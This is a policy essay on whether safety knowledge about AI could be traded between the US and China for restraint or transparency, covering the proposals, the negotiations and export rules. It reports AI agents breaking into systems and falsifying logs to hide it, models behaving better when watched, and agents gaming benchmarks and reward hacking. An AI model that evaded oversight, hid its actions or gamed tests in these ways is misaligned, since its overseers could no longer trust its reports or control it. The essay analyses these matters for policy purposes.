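# Trading AI alignment advances for a rival's restraint or transparency

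## What the bargain is and who could make it

In the proposed bargain, a state or company that has learnt how to make AI systems safer offers that knowledge to a rival. In return, it asks the rival to limit its AI development, admit inspectors or disclose its own safety work. The main case is the United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. Two companies in the same country could make the same kind of deal.

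Here, the leader is the side that has the safety knowledge, and the trailing rival is the competitor that lacks it and is also behind in AI generally. The country with the strongest models does not necessarily know the most about controlling them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose views appear in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that the United States has an advantage in capability and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, but this leaves open which country is ahead on safety.

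### What counts as an alignment advance

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not guarantee that it will follow instructions or tell the truth. Developers then have to train it to do both and check that it does. An alignment advance is a method or finding that makes a system more likely to behave as intended, or that shows when it will not.

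Reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates the kind of alignment advance a leader could trade, although the general method has been public for years and so could not itself be traded. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They set the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance. Developers then adjust the original model until it produces answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. A leader that shared such a method would hand over the instructions for the people who compare answers, the data, the settings, and notes on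 what went wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Researchers call that side effect capability spillover, and it means that a rival who receives a safety method may gain power as well as safety.

A test for deception can give a developer a reason not to release a model, or evidence that a training method has failed, but it doesn't repair the model. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) a programming job with a forbidden shortcut. In half of the runs the agent sees signs that someone is reviewing its work, and in the other half it sees signs that nobody is. If it takes the shortcut in 2% of the watched runs and 20% of the unwatched ones (invented figures), it behaves better when it seems to be watched. The tester then asks the agent what it did and checks the answer against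 the computer's records to catch lying. A model that recognises the test may behave well throughout, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

Both countries have reason to want tests like this. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA. In China, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, lists several dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, including models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. The framework is non-binding guidance, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao pointed out to The Indian Express, but it asks developers to validate safety during training.

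The definition depends on what developers *intend*, and developers can intend harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes AI incidents that involve accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. An alignment advance is relevant to the first kind, but it does little to stop a government from using a perfectly obedient system to attack its enemy.

### Why one country's failure could harm the rest

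An AI agent that gets loose on the internet can cross borders, and the problem is not limited to one country or company. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from the German Marshall Fund, lists other cases from the same summer: Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations, and both Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, acted outside the limits of their safety evaluations.

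None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The concern that AI could cause a global one is an extrapolation, based on the reasoning that a more capable system with the same faults could do much more harm. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An accident could also start a conflict if it were mistaken for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if one country's agents accidentally entered the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Shared risk is the chance that one side's AI causes a catastrophe that also harms the other side and third parties.

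This trade is unusual because the two sides share the risk. A country does not normally endanger itself by refusing to sell oil to a rival, but it may by withholding a working safety technique, because the rival can go on building AI without it. The country with the technique therefore has a reason to want the rival to have it whether or not the rival offers anything in return, and the rival can work this out too.

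### Four arrangements and three prices

Several authors have proposed trading safety knowledge for restraint, but the idea blurs easily into others that have different effects.

*Unconditional sharing* means that the leader publishes or gives away an advance whatever the rival does. If an American laboratory posts its test for deception in AI models online with the code, developers in Beijing can use it immediately. The leader gets a safer rival but can't demand anything else in return.

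In *joint research*, people from both sides work on a problem together and share what they find. Neither side needs to be ahead at the start. The drawback is that each team sees how the other works, which may reveal more than the findings do.

The bargain itself is *conditional sharing*, in which the leader withholds an alignment advance and releases it only if the rival does something specified in return.

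In *trading other goods*, the leader also seeks a promise of restraint, but offers something other than safety knowledge in return, such as advanced chips, tariff cuts or market access. The leader remains free to publish the safety knowledge.

Offering a rival chips is very different from offering it safety knowledge. Chips add to the rival's computing power, but the leader can deliver them in batches and stop. A safety technique is very easy to copy, and the leader cannot take it back once the rival understands it, but a technique that works also reduces the danger to the leader. Chips may also be worth less to the rival than they seem. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under American licence is the H200, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of a "paucity of orders" for it as Chinese firms build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that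 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, Bessent was defending export controls, and weak demand for a second-tier chip is weak evidence about demand for the best one.

Three prices come up most often in discussions of conditional sharing:

- Compute limits: the rival caps the computing power that it uses to train AI systems.
- Inspections: the rival lets outsiders into its laboratories or data centres to check what it is building.
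- Reciprocal disclosure: each side reveals safety findings, test results or incidents to the other.

The first two are forms of restraint or scrutiny, which a trailing rival could easily see as containment. Beijing already sees American safety proposals that way. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace frontier development and for measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of any proposal that combines the two. Even officials who wanted a training method would have the same suspicion of a compute cap offered in exchange for it.

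### Who could make the offer

Governments do the negotiating, but private laboratories hold most of the knowledge. The negotiators in the US-China talks on AI have been Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who work on trade and finance. The two countries are preparing the next round within their framework for economic and trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Officials in those posts can offer concessions on tariffs and export licences, but they do not have alignment tools, such as a test for deception, to trade.

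The people who develop alignment methods work at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China at Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments can count on receiving little information from them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident hotline, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government that can't be sure of learning about an accident would have even more difficulty obtaining a training method to trade.

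Each government can already see some of what its own AI companies do. The Trump administration has set up a review of models before release, which Welch calls nominally voluntary. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators an ongoing place inside laboratories while they train models, but neither country's rules provide for this. An inspection deal would therefore require each government to arrange a kind of access to the other country's laboratories that it does not yet demand from its own.

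A laboratory could also make an offer to another laboratory, such as sharing its test suite if the competitor publishes the results or lets an evaluator in. It could not lift an export control or commit a foreign state to a limit on computing power, so the deals open to it are smaller. The companies have also had little part in the official talks. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. For a deal between states, then, a government needs its own laboratories to cooperate before it has anything to offer, and it is unclear whether it can also stop them from publishing.

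### Where official US-China contact stands

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged views on technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio. President Trump and President Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it.

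They did so in September. After meeting He in New York on 20 September, Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The leaders confirmed both at the Washington summit that ended on 25 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", a bilateral channel for incidents, and another exchange by November. (SI is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar words.

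The incident channel is a modest example of reciprocal disclosure, and neither side has announced that it is offering safety knowledge in exchange. Much of it is still undecided. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line. Earlier hotlines also give some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

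Bessent came closest to putting alignment advances on the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A good test is an alignment advance, so exchanging actual tests would count as sharing. But "best practices" could also mean descriptions of procedures, with nothing a developer could run. Bessent described an exchange and did not demand a compute limit or an inspection as part of it.

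Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Nothing made public from Shenzhen mentions an exchange of safety techniques. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

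The dialogue was due to meet separately. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November, but that report is the only source for the date. On 24 November, before the round was due, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is not yet established whether the teams met on the 27th or, if they did, whether they talked about safety techniques.

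Few specialists who follow the talks expect them to lead to a trade of knowledge for restraint soon. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American technological lead with China, and the experts VOA consulted did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation at all. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan is a little more hopeful about talks, because Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve them, but Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

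## Proposals to trade safety knowledge for restraint, and the alternatives

Several people have proposed what the United States and China could exchange if their governments wanted a deal on AI. In most of these plans, the United States would offer things such as finished AI models, chips or limits on its own development, rather than alignment advances. The main exception is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, but even there neither side would trade safety techniques as a standalone item. Some other authors think the two countries should share safety knowledge without asking for anything in return, and others think they should keep it out of negotiations.

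### Paying with finished AI models

Strategic benefit-sharing means offering another government some of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for its cooperation. In the version for a competitor, the United States would provide narrow AI models that are much more useful for defence than for attack. In return, China would promise to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to undermine the American lead, for instance by stealing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). A suitable model might help a health ministry detect a biological attack early but be of little use to someone planning one.

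The United States would gain time. A developer with rivals close behind has a reason to skip safety tests, but a secure lead would let an American project slow down and run them. China would get protection from some of the dangers of advanced AI without building the most advanced systems itself.

A country that sells access to a finished model keeps more control than one that sells a technique. It can run the model on its own computers and let the buyer query it over the internet. It can also watch for misuse, limit how fast the model runs, or cut off access. The buyer never receives the model and learns little about how the developer made it safe.

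The two sides could enforce the deal by proceeding in small, reversible steps. China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped delivering. International inspectors could check compliance, and each side could leave valuable assets with a third party, which would hand them over to the other side if the owner broke the agreement. But if advanced AI made the United States overwhelmingly powerful, penalties could no longer hurt it and it could stop delivering without consequence. China would have to consider this before giving anything up. For a large sacrifice, such as ending its own advanced AI programme, it might therefore demand a share of power, including a say in how the United States develops and uses its best systems.

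Alignment advances play a small part in this proposal. The United States could invite Chinese scientists to join a technical safety project, or let China add tests to those American models must pass. It is also unclear whether any kind of benefit-sharing would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists it only as an open question. The question is whether benefit-sharing could help countries move from threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects to an agreement with verification.

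### Paying with chips

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the journalist Sebastian Mallaby as one of several writers urging the United States and China to cooperate on AI. One possible trade, which would not involve sharing alignment advances, is for Washington to drop its controls on chip sales in return for a joint non-proliferation strategy to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other states.

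The Chinese obligation is harder to write down than the American one. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains that Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so China would have to block dangerous models before their release. The two governments would need to agree on which models are too dangerous and who tests them.

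The United States could also gain little from supplying the chips. If China let a dangerous model be released anyway, the United States could restore its export controls but could not get back the chips already delivered. China doesn't want terrorists to have AI-designed weapons either, so it may be willing to cooperate on that without getting anything in return. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary published just before the leaders met in Beijing that May, points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers are in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

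### Plan A: both sides open their research

Plan A is part of *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which earlier published *AI 2027*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, called Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues.

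Under the deal, both countries would ban the very fast progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. They would also publish what goes on in the data centres that train the most advanced models. A forum summary of the interview lists alignment techniques among the things they would reveal, along with training methods and model architectures. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

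Plan A therefore includes alignment knowledge in a much larger exchange. An American laboratory would have to reveal both its test for deception and the design of the model it tests. That avoids arguments about whether a technique counts as safety or capability, because both sides disclose everything. The leader would also give up more than it would by trading safety techniques alone, since the country with the better research has more to reveal. In exchange, the United States would get a slower rival whose work it can see, but it would have to slow down too.

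Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a member of the team, describes audited data centres called whitesites. Auditors there check that the monitoring technology works and that nobody has tampered with it. Auditors in the chip factories check that all new chips go to whitesites. The aim is for each government to know where almost all of the other's chips are, with at least 98.5% of China's in whitesites. If China had two million chips (an invented figure), up to 30,000 could still be outside whitesites.

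The plan assumes that the hidden remainder is too small to train a dangerous system. That assumption gets weaker as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computing power. Brundage and Werner (2025) point out in *America First Meets Safety First* that R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, outperformed several top American models while using a fraction of the computing power.

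*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan details how to make computing power visible to the governments, but not how they would decide what to do with what they see. For example, it has no procedure for deciding whether a Chinese experiment should stop if American officials find it alarming and Chinese officials think it is fine. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) is more favourable and treats openness as the main way the two countries would arrive at their rules. Seeing the same research would probably settle some disputes about facts, but the two governments could still easily disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

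### Trading limits for limits

A deal can also leave out safety knowledge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. Each country would accept these limits in exchange for the other doing the same. People would keep access to current AI applications that are safe. The agreement relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other.

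This proposal doesn't need either country to be ahead on safety. Barnett and Scher think the field has no robust way to control superintelligent systems and that learning how could take decades. If they are right, the leader has no alignment advance that would make a rival's superintelligence safe, and a bargain that traded today's techniques and let both sides keep developing AI would give them false confidence. Someone who expects steady progress on alignment has more reason to want the techniques to spread.

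Brundage and Werner suggest a looser deal, which they think suits President Trump's transactional style. The United States would reassure Chinese leaders that it does not mean to use AI to undermine their rule, and the two countries would develop guardrails against catastrophic harm. They argue that leaders who see American AI as a threat to their survival may cut corners on safety or even go to war. Each side would check that the other was keeping its commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. But such tracking is better at detecting a large training run than at revealing what a government plans to do with the model, so China would still have to take much of the American reassurance on trust.

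Brundage and Werner recommend that the United States share safety lessons "where appropriate". They don't think countries can compete on capabilities while sharing everything about safety, because the two are so closely connected.

### Sharing safety knowledge without a price

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, does think the connection is loose enough for a general rule. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, asked the two governments to declare alignment and control research a public good. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Both countries would commit to publishing their latest work. The Center also wanted them to discuss slowing AI development, but it did not propose publication in exchange for a slowdown.

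The Center argues that better alignment techniques do not give a country or company a long-term competitive advantage, and that a developer who keeps the best technique secret makes it more likely that somebody else will build a system nobody can control. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing, especially if Chinese developers built the research into open-weight models used around the world. But the recommendation covers only alignment and control, and the Center supports American vigilance over other technology because of China's record of appropriating foreign intellectual property.

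The claim about competitive advantage is the weakest of these because safety techniques can also improve capabilities. For example, a company that had kept reinforcement learning from human feedback secret could have gained an advantage. But the argument about danger doesn't depend on that claim. A leader that loses some commercial advantage by publishing can still be better off if publication prevents an accident that would have harmed it.

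Publication helps only if developers in the other country use the research, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. The rise in papers shows that Chinese researchers are interested in the subject, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether a company that doesn't report its tests has adopted a published technique.

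The Chinese commentator Zheng Youde supports a more cautious version in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026). He describes the Center's idea as sharing alignment and control research where the safety gain clearly exceeds the risk of spreading capabilities, which is stricter than routinely publishing the latest work. He would exclude model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data. He also thinks the two countries can learn from each other, because the United States is strong in alignment research and in testing advanced models, while China has experience of registering models, setting technical standards and labelling AI-generated content. A trailing rival could therefore offer regulatory experience instead of restraint in exchange for alignment knowledge, though an American laboratory may not want that experience much.

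MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend an even less formal exchange, in which technical experts share best practices without negotiating over them. Export controls, open-source policy and access to American models would not be up for discussion. In an earlier article, they count alignment techniques among the recognised defences against harmful AI. They also argue that the United States has a selfish reason to discuss these techniques, because a risk evaluation found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with biological weapons. Such an exchange needs no enforcement because neither side has promised anything, but each side can therefore hold back its best work.

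Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own testing and accident response out of self-interest. The two governments would then talk so that each understands the other's fears and what it is doing about them. Without these talks, Sheehan expects each to assume that its rival is sacrificing safety to win the race.

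In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke draws on Sheehan's argument and opposes a package deal, especially one that trades tariff truces or chip access for promises about cross-border risks. She traces Beijing's suspicion of American safety proposals to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Tying safety to trade, she argues, would give Chinese officials more reason for suspicion. She wants safety talks kept separate from the economic contest.

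Thorbecke's examples are tariffs and chips, but her reasoning applies at least as strongly to withholding an alignment advance. A country that kept a safety technique from its rival to win a compute cap would be using safety to restrict the rival, as Beijing fears. Her alternative, visibility, can calm a government that overestimates how reckless its rival is, but it doesn't limit a rival that really is reckless. China would need a reason to accept such a limit, and the proposed bargains try to offer one.

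### Who should move first, according to Beijing

Chinese commentators also separate safety from competition, but they expect the United States to concede first. Liu Chong directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. On 28 September 2026, days after the Washington summit, he published a proposal for the new dialogue. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, explains that the two countries would not have to adopt the same AI policies or share model parameters and core technologies.

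Liu wants governments, companies and researchers on the two sides to agree on language that defines how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, what counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He doesn't think anyone can draw a permanent line between safe and unsafe AI while the technology changes so fast, so the two sides would keep monitoring the risks and adjusting their response. An agreed threshold for stopping training could later form part of a deal on restraint, but Liu does not propose offering alignment advances in exchange.

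He does ask American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because outsiders can't easily assess the closed models that most of them build. The Korean journalist 최헌규, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), reports that Liu would also like mature, widely usable safety tools to become public goods. The Center for American Progress takes a similar position but wants both countries to publish their latest research, whereas a developer could satisfy Liu's request while keeping its newest methods secret until they matured.

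The state broadcaster CCTV made a similar demand in a post before the September talks, asking whether the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks Americans are already doing much of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

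Chinese state media were harsher about Amodei's call to pace AI development. According to CNA, China Daily called it part of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times added that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI globally. The Center for American Progress makes the same argument against secrecy, though a Chinese newspaper has an obvious interest in making it. A Chinese negotiator could use this argument to reject a compute cap and ask for the safety technique anyway.

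### What former negotiators think is feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, tested some of these hopes by polling two groups of experts. The first had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The second works on AI safety in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the poll before the September summit.

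Both groups rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The people with experience of official dialogues rated only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China, and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic.

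Kimmel's discussion of the results doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how the five-point ratings became percentages, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the 50% line. The former officials may be more accurate because they have watched talks with China fail, or they may be too pessimistic because they are judging a new danger by past disputes.

They may have had in mind something like the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to use an alignment advance only for safety would have the same flaw.

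Kimmel is also sceptical of Plan A, which includes a declaration of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. China has been reluctant to accept the transparency and restraint that arms control requires. In nuclear weapons, it appears to be racing to catch up with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. Kimmel expects it to behave the same way on AI. That is a serious problem for any bargain aimed at a trailing rival, which would have to accept limits just when it most wants to catch up.

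The topics Kimmel ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. These topics mostly concern people who would misuse AI. A method for training models to refuse dangerous requests would be an alignment advance useful for some of them, but a test for whether a model deceives its developers would have little to do with any of them. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group that shares information its members lose little by sharing, then moving on to closer cooperation.

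## Which alignment knowledge can be held back, and for how long

A leader can trade an alignment advance only while the rival can't get it any other way. The rival might read about it, steal it, hire someone who knows it or work it out alone. If the rival expects to find an equivalent method within six months, the trade gets it the method at most six months sooner, and it won't offer more restraint or transparency than that is worth.

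Suppose the rival has a 10% chance each month of finding a technique by itself (an invented figure). The chance that it still lacks the technique after n months is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 53% after six months and 28% after a year. If the monthly chance of finding it were 30% instead, the six-month figure would be about 12%.

The rival also has to know that it has a problem. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American developers debate. A lab that has never caught its models deceiving anyone is unlikely to find a fix for deception, but it also won't offer much in exchange for one. The leader has the most leverage after the rival has seen a failure and before it has found a fix.

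The period in which alignment knowledge about AI agents can be held back may already be ending. A DeepSeek paper co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

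### What a laboratory can keep to itself

Once a laboratory publishes a method, it can no longer trade that method for a rival's restraint or transparency. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic developed fixes for alignment failures, and its code and benchmarks were put online. Chinese developers are likely to notice such work quickly. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz says that a large Chinese technology company has an agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and files a report.

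Unpublished training recipes are easier to keep secret. A recipe includes the data, the order of the training steps and the settings. Anthropic has one for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues report the finished model's scores but don't explain how another company could reproduce the training.

Public papers alone have not made every developer's models equally resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal to help with something harmful. In a comparison by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. Secret methods may explain part of the gap, but the other companies may simply have put less effort into the problem. If secrecy is the explanation, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their methods from American competitors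 as well as Chinese ones.

An alignment method kept secret can still be stolen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players run governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Players risk nothing by stealing in a game, so this is weak evidence about how often real theft would succeed. But it suggests that people who think through a race expect theft.

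Internal test suites are good candidates for withholding because a developer can publish the results without the questions. The developer also has a safety reason to withhold the questions, since anyone who knows them can train a model to pass the test. In ten cases, Chen and colleagues caught their agents trying this by creating training data that copied a benchmark's format.

Many Chinese laboratories also withhold the details of their internal safety testing, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, *The Indian Express* reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested the others privately, so an American negotiator could offer a test for deception without knowing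 that a Chinese laboratory already had one as good.

Whether a developer can hold back data and tools depends largely on how it distributes them. Petri, a program that puts a model through simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, is open source, so nobody can trade access to it. If a tool runs only on its owner's computers, the owner can refuse access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese news report. Those are general-purpose models, but a laboratory could control access to an auditing tool in the same way.

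Engineers also know things they never write down, such as which test results to distrust and when to abandon a training run. This know-how, which also matters in nuclear transfers, is hard to steal from a server, but people take it with them when they change jobs. A European professor on the founding board of an AI safety hub that opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing in July 2026 is moving to the city. A confidentiality agreement can stop a departing employee from handing over documents, but the employee will still remember which approaches failed.

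AI developers seem to be disclosing less than they used to. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open they are, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index. This may not mean they are sharing less alignment research, because the commentary mentions training data and model size, and a company could hide both while still publishing its safety research.

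### Who can stop publication

The company that develops an alignment method decides first whether to share it. It may publish the method to attract researchers or to make its competitors' systems safer, or keep it secret because it improves the company's own products. Anthropic released the method for automated research but kept its full training process for Claude secret.

The US government's main legal tool is the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses. They exclude information that is already public. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily share widely, if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

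Export law is much better at stopping a private handover than at stopping publication. If a laboratory develops a test for deception and posts it online for anyone to read, the regulations do not cover it. If the laboratory keeps the test as a trade secret, the regulations apply, and giving it to an engineer in Beijing is an export. Showing it to a Chinese citizen in the laboratory's San Francisco office can also count as an export. Even then, the laboratory needs a licence only if the rules restrict that kind of technology, that recipient or that use.

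Washington can also classify research that it owns, pays for or controls, which would cover a government alignment project but not most of the work at private companies. It can put pressure on a company, as it did with the order to Anthropic, although that order restricted the use of a product, not the publication of ideas. A ban on publishing alignment research would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued over export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption code, and a federal district court ruled in his favour.

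A government would also have to keep more than one laboratory from publishing. If Anthropic agreed to hold back a technique but Google or a university found and published the same thing, the government would lose its leverage. The US government could probably withhold an advance if everyone who had it cooperated, but it would struggle if a determined laboratory wanted to publish.

Beijing has more control over what its companies disclose. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that laboratories can disclose such findings only as far as the government lets them.

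China has also proposed export controls that could affect alignment knowledge. In October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 23 AI technologies. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that the licensing rules would cover the weights, source code and architecture of frontier models, along with technology that improves their training. A model can fall under these rules by ranking among the world's top ten on measures that include safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. So a Chinese developer could need a licence to export its technology partly because its model was unusually safe.

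The draft would not cover open-source technology or research that is already public. Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register with the commerce ministry, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the ministry has not settled which activities the requirement covers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) similarly notes that the export of an AI model is harder to define than the export of a metal ingot. In both countries, a government that wanted to trade an alignment advance would have to act before anyone published it.

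### How quickly a rival could catch up

Chinese research on AI safety is growing fast. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report Concordia AI published in May 2024, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months. By the middle of 2026, Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

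The Korea Times reported that monthly output recently grew about 60% in ten months. At that rate, it would double about every 15 months (10 × ln 2 / ln 1.6). The longer rise from 15 papers to between 50 and 60 implies about the same pace, if Concordia counted the same way throughout.

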